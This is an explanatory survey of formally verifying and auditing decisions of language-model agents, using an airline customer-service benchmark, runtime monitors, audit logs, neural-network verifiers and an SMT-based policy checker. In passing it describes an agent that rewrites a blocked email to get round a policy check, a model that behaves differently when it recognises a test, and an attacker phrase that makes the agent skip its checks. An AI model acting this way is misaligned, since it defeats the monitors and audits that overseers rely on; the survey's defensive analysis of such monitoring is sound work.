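# Formal verification of decisions by language-model agents, and what audit trails can establish

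## What a guarantee about an agent can refer to

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, usually a call to outside software, and reads the result before choosing the next. Such agents write code, handle customer requests, send email and move money, and some of these actions are irreversible. Formal verification and auditing can both offer some assurance about agents. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically, in advance, that every behaviour of a modelled system satisfies a stated requirement. Auditing uses records to try to establish afterwards what the agent did and whether the rules allowed it. The value of a proof or a record depends on what it is about and what its makers had to assume.

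### The agent loop

Researchers often test agents on the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of tasks in which an agent serves customers under a written policy. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes a revised version of the airline's policy. Under the revised policy, the agent may not cancel a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. The booking software checks none of these conditions, so a cancel request that breaks the policy still goes through.

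Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, an uninsured economy ticket. The customer booked at 18:00 on 14 May, and it is now 15:00 on 15 May. The model receives the policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. It then produces either text for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. With the tools that He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use for this domain, a correct run looks like this:

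| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv | RES123 | economy, no insurance, booking time 14 May 18:00 |
| 2 | No-Flown | RES123 | true |
| 3 | Hours-Diff | 14 May 18:00, 15 May 15:00 | 21 |
| 4 | Cancel-Resv | RES123, "change of plan" | cancelled |

This ordered list of calls, with their arguments and results, is the trace. He et al. write it as σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩, where a is the tool, x its arguments and r the result. Nothing in the loop forces the model to carry out step 2. If nobody has flown, a model that skips the check and cancels straight away will leave the database in the same state as one that checks first. He et al. would call the run without the check useful, because the final state matches the task, but not conformant, because the trace breaks a rule.

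### Four objects of a proof

A proof about this agent could concern the network's outputs, the plan, the single tool call, or the effect in the world.

The language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetical function that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. A proof about its outputs would establish that the network never produces a certain output for any input in a defined set. For example, it might establish that the network never produces a cancel call when the booking is too old and no other ground for cancelling applies. This is difficult because someone has to write a formula that defines the set of all conversations in which the booking is too old. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) distinguishes properties of the learned model itself, such as robustness or fairness, from system-level properties, where the network is one component among others.

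Some systems have the model write a plan before it makes the first tool call. In *Soteria*, a plan is a graph whose edges are tool calls and whose branches depend on earlier results. Before anything irreversible happens, a proof about the plan covers every branch, including the one where the booking turns out to be 26 hours old. The proof does not guarantee that the model will follow the plan.

To check a single tool call, a checker adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace would break a rule. This is easier than proving that a plan will not break a rule, because the checker handles one concrete value (21 hours), while the plan verifier has to handle every possible value. A runtime monitor is software outside the model that performs this check and can block the call before it runs.

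People ultimately care about an agent's effect on the world, and a proof about that effect needs a model of the world. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is well defined, with systems whose environment includes people. A call can follow the rules and still have the wrong effect. Under the airline policy, for example, the agent asks for a user id and a reservation id but no other proof of identity, so a stranger who has both could get someone else's trip cancelled without any call breaking a rule.

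### The form of a guarantee and its assumptions

Formal verification takes three inputs, as *Sciduction* (2012) lists them: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier answers yes or no, and with a no it typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. For an agent, Φ is a specification, that is, a policy rule or other requirement in the form of a formula that a machine can check. He and colleagues formalise the ban on cancelling a partly flown trip roughly as follows:

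∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

The formula requires every cancel call c in the trace to be preceded (≺) by a flown check c′ that concerned the same reservation (rid) and returned true. The run in the table satisfies it, but would violate it without the table's second line, whatever the real state of the trip.

A successful proof shows that if the environment behaves as E describes, every run of S satisfies Φ. For agents, four assumptions matter most. Complete mediation and correct tool behaviour are premises of the proof, and without them the real system has runs that the model lacks. The other two assumptions, that the formal rule states the policy correctly and that the facts it is applied to are true, connect the theorem to the policy. If either is false, the proof can still be valid while the airline cancels bookings it should have kept.

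Complete mediation is the condition that no action reaches the outside world without passing through the monitor. Meeting it takes little work in the airline benchmark, because all the agent's tool calls already run through a single method. The case study in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) overrides that method to check every call that changes the database. Other systems have more ways to act on the outside world. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the classic analysis of monitors, Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages holds only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including those deep in the program. He also requires isolation, meaning that the monitored program must be unable to alter the monitor's state.

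A formula may also fail to express what the policy means, which is a specification error. To illustrate their method, He and colleagues use the rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within 24 hours. This works as a teaching example, but as the airline's actual rule it would stop a business-class passenger from cancelling on the third day, which the policy allows. Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. The airline's agent must obtain an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the booking database. The policy lists such actions in brackets, including booking, modifying flights and editing baggage, but not cancelling. Whoever writes the formula has to decide whether the list is complete or only gives examples.

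Evidence on how often language models get such translations right is limited and uneven. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. In the airline case study, the agent's own model compiled the policy into 16 rules in one pass, and these gave the expected verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Even one failed test can mean that a rule treats a whole class of customers wrongly. The two tasks are too different to compare directly.

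A guarantee also assumes that the checker receives the right facts. A solver that tests whether the facts are consistent with the 24-hour rule will approve the cancellation if it receives a false booking time that satisfies the rule, for example because a model misread the time from the conversation (an extraction error). The booking time is recorded in a database, but whether the customer's reason counts as illness, and so is covered by the insurance, is a matter of interpretation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes the same distinction between counting transfers against a cap, which a program can do exactly, and deciding whether an email contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can do. More discriminating rules use more of the trace, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they then depend on parts of the trace that an attacker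 can write to.

Finally, the proofs in *Soteria* are sound only if each real tool satisfies its contract, which states what must hold before a call and what will hold after it. Suppose Hours-Diff ignores time zones and returns 21 when 26 hours have passed. The plan then branches correctly on the wrong number and makes a forbidden cancellation, even though the proof is still valid. Checking the contract at run time would catch the error only if the contract's author had written time zones into it.

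### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

Whether a specification is a safety property or a liveness property determines which mechanism can guarantee it. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that some required event eventually happens. A run violates a safety property at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. An unfinished run that has not yet satisfied a liveness property might still do so.

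Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce only by observing the steps of a run and stopping it before a violation. He derived three conditions from the information available to such a monitor.

- It sees one run at a time, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. This already excludes information flow in the strict sense, because whether a secret leaks in one run depends on what other possible runs would have shown.
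- It does not know the future. The run might end at any step, so the monitor has to reject a beginning that fails the test even if a later step would have put things right. For an enforceable policy, then, every continuation of a failing beginning must fail too.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violating run must have a finite beginning that already fails.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, and a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) describe them as policies for which the sequence of actions is enough to judge compliance and nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run.

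Such a monitor can enforce the flown check. If the agent proposes Cancel-Resv and the trace contains no earlier No-Flown for that reservation, making the call would violate the rule, and no later event could change that. The monitor therefore correctly blocks the call.

Another rule, which Ray uses, is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the monitor allows a proposed payment, the confirmation may never come, and stopping the run would only make the failure permanent. If the monitor blocks the payment, it stops an agent that might have confirmed in the next step. Ray notes that a monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must allow or block each irreversible call as it comes cannot do this. Delaying the payment would often fail for agents anyway, because an agent usually needs the payment's result before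 it has anything to confirm.

A monitor can enforce some deadlines but not others. "The agent confirms within ten steps" is a safety property, because ten steps without a confirmation violate it irreversibly. A monitor can enforce it by ending the run at step nine, which satisfies the formula but leaves the customer without an answer. "The refund arrives within seven business days" is also a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it. As Schneider observes of a similar rule, a mechanism can halt a program but not the passage of time. A monitor can enforce the 24-hour limit on cancelling because it only has to block cancellation calls made after the limit.

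Stopping a run never breaks a rule that a monitor of this type can enforce, so a monitor that stops every run before its first call enforces all such rules. An agent that does nothing can therefore reach 100 per cent conformance, which is the share of runs without a violation. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation.

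Schneider's limit applies to mechanisms that monitor only the run so far. He explicitly excludes theorem provers, which analyse all possible runs of a program before it starts. A proof about a plan can thus cover some obligations that a monitor cannot. One of the test domains in *Soteria* requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan contains that step. This does not establish that the agent will follow such a path.

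### Logs and audit trails

Most software writes logs, but developers record what helps them find faults and delete the logs when space runs short. An audit trail is a record of an agent's actions and their context, kept so that others can examine it later. Those people may have questions the developers did not anticipate. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) names three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It defines accountability as the ability to answer the last two. Auditability is the system property that makes those answers possible, and auditing is the process of reconstructing them from evidence.

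A log can show that an agent took an action without showing whether the action was permitted. Suppose the airline's log contains the entry "Cancel-Resv, RES123, success, 15:02" but no booking time. An auditor can tell that the reservation was cancelled, but not whether this happened within 24 hours of booking. Nian and colleagues therefore give a rule three possible verdicts: comply, violate, and undecidable from the record. They also prove that if a field the rule needs is absent from every relevant entry, the verdict is undecidable however many events the log contains.

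An auditor also needs to know the context of an action. In one example, an agent sends an email after a human approved it, but the record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent had changed the text and tried again. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent was trying to get round the policy.

Missing entries are harder to interpret than incomplete ones. If the log has no No-Flown call, either the agent skipped the check or the software failed to record it, and Nian and colleagues concede that their coverage measure does not distinguish between these cases. Complete mediation also helps here. If every call must pass through one component that writes an entry before letting the call run, a missing entry is good evidence that the call never ran, provided that nobody has altered the record since.

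The record may include the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before it answers or acts. This establishes what the model wrote, but showing that the text reflects what caused the agent to cancel requires separate evidence.

Responsibility for an agent's actions extends beyond the model. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not who set the task. A similar but smaller problem arises with a single agent. A cancellation 30 hours after booking could result from a call that bypassed the monitor, an error in the formula, or a tool that miscounted the hours. To distinguish these causes, an auditor needs the version of the rules in force, the facts the monitor received, and the result it returned, as well as the list of calls.

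## Proving properties of the neural network itself

The most direct guarantee about an agent would be a proof about the neural network that chooses its actions. Researchers have produced such proofs, most famously in aviation, for networks that are far smaller than language models and take a few numbers as input.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers originally stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the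 networks' inputs vary continuously, so faults could lie between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought to rule out such faults by proof.

Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. Each output is the score of one advisory, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement is that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft (the intruder) is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues expressed "near and approaching from the left" as a region of inputs:

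| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 250 to 400 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, anticlockwise from own heading | 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | within 0.005 radians of directly opposite |
| Own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 400 feet per second |

The output condition is that "strong right" has the lowest of the five scores. Reluplex searches the region for a point that violates this condition. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. Here the constraints describe the region, the network and a violation of the condition. If they cannot all be true together, the property holds at every point in the region.

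The hidden units make this search hard. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, a function known as ReLU. Once the signs of these sums are fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which fast methods can solve. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

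Verifiers make the search manageable by combining bound propagation with case-splitting. A small example network from Katz and colleagues shows how. It has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. Suppose the output must never exceed 1 when x lies between −1 and 1.

- Bound propagation carries the input range through the network layer by layer. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which cannot happen.
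- Case-splitting considers x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. If x ≥ 0, the units equal x and 0, and the output is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, they equal 0 and −x, and the output is again at most 1. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

In a larger network, each split tightens the bounds on other units and often determines whether they are active. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often determined whether all the others were active.

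The proof of the strong-right property still took 58,914 splits and more than five hours. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a real fault in one network, which could follow a weak-left advisory with one that the lookup table would not have given. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The error was in the specification, which was stricter than what people wanted.

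Even the successful proofs have two limits. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and although Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error, they could not guarantee that it never affects a result. The proofs also cover only the network's advisories. Whether aircraft that follow them avoid each other depends on how the aircraft move and on what the network advises next. In *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, the report of a competition on such closed-loop behaviour, Sasaki and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from the open-loop question of what one network outputs for one input.

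### Network verification in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verification tools on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three of them decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The improvement over Reluplex comes partly from graphics processors, which all three tools use, and partly from better bound propagation.

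The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in that benchmark, showing each time that altering certain pixels by a limited amount does not change the classification. Size is only one source of difficulty. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

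The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. They can't check a claim that a property holds in this way, so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second and had no such errors on record. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that other software can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a result has to trust the verifier's code.

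The benchmark closest to language, safeNLP, tests a classifier with 128 hidden units. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The classifier then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of generated variants with the same meaning. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two leading tools decided all 1,080 cases, and the property held in 418. But the box only approximates the sentence's meaning, so a paraphrase outside the generated set may lie outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

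### What has been proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, a type of network whose attention layers multiply computed values together and apply functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses two transformers that classify images. Its designers deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this is weak evidence because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would rarely be caught. ACT also gave wrong answers on other benchmarks.

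Most results for language models are local robustness certificates, which guarantee that an output stays the same for all inputs close to a given input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each certificate guarantees that GPT-2's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under any change of size up to ε in the numerical representation of the input. For ε = 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 text samples. Replacing a word typically changes this representation by much more than 0.002.

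These certificates are also not strict proofs. The method includes a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, an attack changed the predicted token in two cases the method had certified. The researchers raised it to 2.0, after which no attack succeeded in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good experimental evidence for the multiplier, but it does not rule out failures in other cases.

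Other certificates measure closeness by how many words differ. In *CluCERT* (2025), a certificate with radius d means that a text classifier gives the same answer for every sentence that differs from the original in at most d tokens. This helps against misspellings and synonyms, but a robust answer can still be wrong. "Please cancel RES123" and "Please keep RES123" differ in one word, and an agent that treated them alike would be wrong about one of them.

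Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved statements about all possible inputs. Their transformers read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. Each has a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. The theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is a random input sequence, l the correct answer, M the model, and f equals 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise. All sequences are equally likely, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences.

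The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models compute their answer: they give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. A proof can then check fewer cases and assume the worst about the others. The averages over 151 trained models show the price:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
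|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of how the model works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, so the lower figures reflect only what the shorter proofs fail to capture. One short proof guarantees an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. Some parts of a network look like noise to the researchers, and a short proof has to assume that this noise combines in the most harmful way. The error then grows from one component to the next.

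*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2 by making a narrower claim. It verifies a circuit, a part of the network that explains one behaviour, on an explicit list of prompts, one at a time and in exact arithmetic. In a version without the last normalisation step, it also calculates how far the values just before the output can move without changing the chosen token. The score of token t is a weighted sum of these values with weights u_t. If the chosen token y leads token t by a margin m_{y,t}, the safe distance is

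ρ = min over t ≠ y of m_{y,t} / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the weights. With a lead of 3 and differences that add up to 60, each value can move by just under 0.05 before that competitor catches up. The result is exact, but it applies only to the listed prompts, and customers do not choose their messages from a list.

### Bounds on the probability of an output

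Because the software around a language model usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different actions. For a given prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) defines verification as computing the total probability of all responses that satisfy a condition Φ:

P = Σ μ(s) · 1[s ⊨ Φ]

Here μ(s) is the probability of the complete response s, and the last factor is 1 if s satisfies Φ and 0 otherwise. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to check individually, so BEAVER computes a lower and an upper bound on P. Suppose the verifier has found that responses with a total probability of 0.90 satisfy Φ and responses with a total probability of 0.04 violate it, and has not examined the rest. Then P lies between 0.90 and 0.96. If the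 operator requires P to be at least 0.95, the verifier has to examine more responses to determine whether the model meets that requirement.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling rarely produces one from a model trained to avoid them, so the lower bound is usually zero. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful text, which raises the lower bound while keeping it rigorous. This can prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous on a prompt, but showing that it is safe requires a low upper bound.

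These methods scale to large models better than network verifiers do, because they only run the model and do not reason about its weights. Their results are also closer to what an agent's operator wants to know. But a BEAVER bound covers only one prompt, and it requires a condition that a program can check in the response text.

### Obstacles of cost and obstacles of definition

These results fall short of a proof that an agent decides correctly partly because of the computation such a proof would require. Models that run agents typically have billions of parameters, and the bounds computed for them loosen with every layer. The model also produces a tool call one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a call of 30 tokens has to follow 30 runs of the network, each dependent on the earlier ones. Faster hardware and better algorithms can reduce all of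 these difficulties.

The remaining obstacles would persist even if verification were instantaneous, because someone still has to specify what to prove. For ACAS Xu, five ranges are enough to describe a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, but no comparable ranges describe all the conversations in which a customer's reason for cancelling counts as illness. Verifiers can handle regions such as all points within a small distance of one input, or a box around known paraphrases, but these regions do not correspond to sets of inputs with the same meaning.

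The output condition can be similarly hard to specify. For the 24-hour rule, a formula can specify which tool calls are allowed once the booking time is known. But if a customer asks for "a sensible alternative flight", no formula separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A proof could still establish that the agent books only flights with free seats, but this would leave most of the decision unverified.

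The standard final step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. If the software samples from all tokens, any such model could produce a forbidden cancel call, however well trained it is. A proof about the network can therefore only limit the probability of such a call, and someone has to decide what limit is acceptable. Software can exclude certain tokens before sampling, but then the guarantee comes from that software rather than from the network.

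Researchers who expect progress can point to the ACAS Xu results, where computation time fell from hours to less than two minutes over nine years. Gross and colleagues argue that understanding a specific model makes proofs about all its inputs computationally feasible. In their experiments, a more faithful explanation of the model gave a tighter bound for a proof of similar length. Ladner and colleagues report quick adoption of a new specification language that can express relations between several networks or several runs of one network. safeNLP's designers suggest a more modest use, with a small verified classifier filtering the inputs of a larger system. This is plausible for narrow questions, but the filter still depends on the unverified model that turns sentences into numbers.

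Most of these arguments concern how much work a proof takes. Better explanations of networks might eventually also help define what to prove, for example by identifying an internal value that reliably represents "the booking is too old", but none of the results above does this for a deployed agent. Other approaches aim to verify something easier to define, such as the steps of a plan or, in the proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, effects within an explicit model of the world.

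### What a clean test record establishes

Testing requires only a way to draw example inputs, not a formula that describes them all. *Lumos* (2025) certifies language-model systems by drawing prompts independently from a defined distribution, counting the acceptable responses and calculating an interval for the true rate at a chosen confidence level.

The calculation is simple if no run contains a violation. If each run violates a rule with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

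(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1 per cent, so the test is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 1,000 violations in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. A single violation in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. The Clopper-Pearson method, which earlier certifiers of this kind use, gives about 3.7/n for a clean record at the same confidence, because it allots half of the 5 per cent error allowance to the lower end of the interval.

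The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester writes 30 customer requests and runs each 100 times, the 3,000 runs include only 30 independent requests. Even if none of them ever leads to a violation, up to about 10 per cent of the requests that customers might send could still cause one. The tester also has to recognise violations. If the check misses half of them, a bound of 0.1 per cent doubles to 0.2 per cent.

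The bound also applies only to one model, one set of instructions and tools, and one mix of requests. A new model version, a revised policy or a holiday season with more cancellations can change the rate, and the old runs do not show by how much. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also changes the distribution of responses. The same problem arises if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in them.

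The bound is least useful against an adversary, because it limits only the average violation rate over the distribution of requests that the tester sampled. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the airline agent skip its checks, and it occurs in one of 100,000 ordinary requests. A test with 3,000 independent requests has a 97 per cent chance of never containing it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it in every request and get a violation rate of 100 per cent. The tester could include known attacks in the distribution, but the bound would cover only attacks drawn from that distribution. A correct check outside the model blocks a forbidden call however often an attacker makes the model propose it.

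## An airline agent whose rules are checked by a solver

A check outside the model blocks forbidden calls reliably only if it contains the right rules and receives the right facts. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) built such a check for the airline in τ²-bench, using an SMT solver to decide whether to allow each call. They also describe policy encodings that failed, which show in detail how a check can end up with the wrong rules or the wrong facts.

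### From a proposed call to a verdict

Before the agent runs, a domain expert translates the written policy into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. The expert declares a variable for everything the policy depends on, such as the booking time or the customer's membership tier, and writes constraints that connect these variables. The expert also writes a schema for each tool, listing the variables that need a value before the solver can check a call and naming one variable that represents permission, such as "cancellation allowed". Tools that the policy never restricts have an empty schema and skip the check.

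Each time the agent proposes a call, the following happens:

1. The checker intercepts the call and looks up the tool's schema.
2. A language model reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in a value for each variable in the schema.
3. The checker adds these values to the encoding, together with the statement that the call is allowed.
4. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, searches for values of the remaining variables that make all the constraints true together.
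5. If such values exist (the result is SAT), the call runs. If none exist (UNSAT), the checker blocks the call and sends the agent a minimal set of constraints that contradict each other.

After a block, the agent can revise its plan and try again. After three failed revisions, control returns to the customer. Winston and colleagues set this limit partly because a rule may be encoded incorrectly, and without a limit the agent could keep retrying against it forever.

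Only Z3's search has a mathematical guarantee. The values it works with come from a language model, and the constraints come from whoever encoded the policy. The checker also tests each call against a snapshot of facts, so checking rules about the order of calls would require the trace as well.

### The cancellation rule

Take reservation RES123 again, the uninsured economy ticket. Nobody has flown and the airline has not cancelled the flight, but this time the customer asks to cancel 60 hours after booking. The policy forbids this. One of the encodings that Winston and colleagues tried contained the 24-hour rule in this form:

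hours ≤ 24 → allowed

The language model correctly reports hours = 60, and the checker adds allowed = true. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Here the first part is false, so the constraint holds whatever value "allowed" has. Z3 returns SAT and the cancellation goes through, because nothing in the encoding forbids it. This specification error is easy to make because people usually take "you may cancel within 24 hours" to mean "and not later" as well, but the formula leaves that out.

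The repair is to add the "only if", together with the policy's other grounds for cancelling:

allowed → not flown ∧ (hours ≤ 24 ∨ cancelled by airline ∨ business class ∨ insured for this reason)

All four grounds are false for RES123, so the formula requires "allowed" to be false, but the checker has asserted that it is true. Z3 reports UNSAT, and the checker blocks the call. The explanation to the agent contains the rule, the assertion that the call is allowed, and the four facts that rule out the grounds. It omits the fact that nobody has flown, which plays no part in the contradiction.

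Now suppose the language model records the time since booking as 10 hours instead of 60, perhaps because the customer wrote "I only booked ten hours ago" or because the model subtracted the dates wrongly. The first ground for cancellation is then true, so Z3 returns SAT and the forbidden cancellation goes through, although every formula is correct. Z3 cannot detect this extraction error because 10 hours is a possible value.

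Winston and colleagues added timestamp conversions to their encoding, which moves some of the date arithmetic from the model to the solver. The model still has to pick the right time from a conversation that may mention several.

Both kinds of error can also block calls that the policy permits, for example if the model reads 60 hours instead of 10. A customer who is wrongly refused will probably complain, but a wrongly permitted cancellation is harder to notice because the booking software reports success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found in an experiment on the same airline that 78 per cent of an unchecked agent's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error.

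### Results on the airline benchmark

The airline domain has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and GPT-4o extracted the facts for the checker. Winston and colleagues ran each task four times with the checker and four times without it.

Without the checker, about half of the agent's write calls (calls that change the database) were invalid. With it, the share fell to 29 per cent. The checker also reduced the number of correct write calls. Overall task success improved only slightly.

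Consistency improved more clearly. The benchmark measures it as the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, which falls as k rises. From one attempt to four, this chance fell by 26 per cent with the checker and by 40 per cent without it. If these are relative declines, an agent that succeeds on half of its single attempts would succeed on all four attempts in 37 per cent of tasks with the checker and 30 per cent without it.

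Z3 gives correct answers about the constraints it receives, but 29 per cent of write calls remained invalid. Some of these calls may have complied with the policy. Winston and colleagues compare write calls with those the benchmark expects, so a call the policy permits can apparently count as invalid because it changes the wrong booking. The others could come from weak rules or false facts. The paper does not break down the invalid calls by cause or give confidence intervals for the 200 runs in each condition.

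### Four attempts to encode the policy

Winston and colleagues arrived at their final encoding after three methods had failed.

| Method | Outcome | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes SMT-LIB directly | Often would not run | Syntax errors, undefined symbols, incomplete rules |
| The model repairs its code with the help of Z3's error messages | 50 to 60 lines with correct syntax | Many essential constraints missing |
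| The Automated Reasoning tool in Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building AI applications | About 600 lines | Many rules too weak, including the 24-hour rule |
| The same tool with custom instructions, followed by manual review and repair | The encoding used in the test | Needs expert labour |

The repair loop fixed the errors that Z3 reports, but Z3 does not report missing rules. An encoding with too few constraints is still consistent, and it allows more calls than a complete one. The third method looked much better when a language model compared its encoding with the policy and put the coverage at about 95 per cent. But coverage does not show whether a rule is strong enough. The encoding included the 24-hour rule, for example, but left out the part that forbids calls.

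In the final version, people defined missing variables, simplified declarations and looked for weak implications by running the benchmark and repairing the rules that failed. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the test. The paper mentions no separate set of evaluation tasks, so the encoding may work less well on new requests.

### How often translation into logic succeeds

The range of 24.8 to 34.2 per cent that Dantas and colleagues report for correct translations comes from one benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). It tests how well language models translate descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which standard planning software can read. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but only 24.8 per cent described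 the right problem. About 70 per cent of the translations would therefore have produced a working plan for a different task.

To measure this, Zuo and colleagues needed a way to tell whether two different PDDL texts mean the same thing. Their algorithm turns each text into a graph of objects and facts, adds the goal facts that the text leaves implicit, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. It requires a correct reference translation, and the fast version covers only three domains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reuses the test for those domains but has to compare structure alone for others, such as logistics. A new company policy has no comparable reference, because the company is still trying to find the correct formula.

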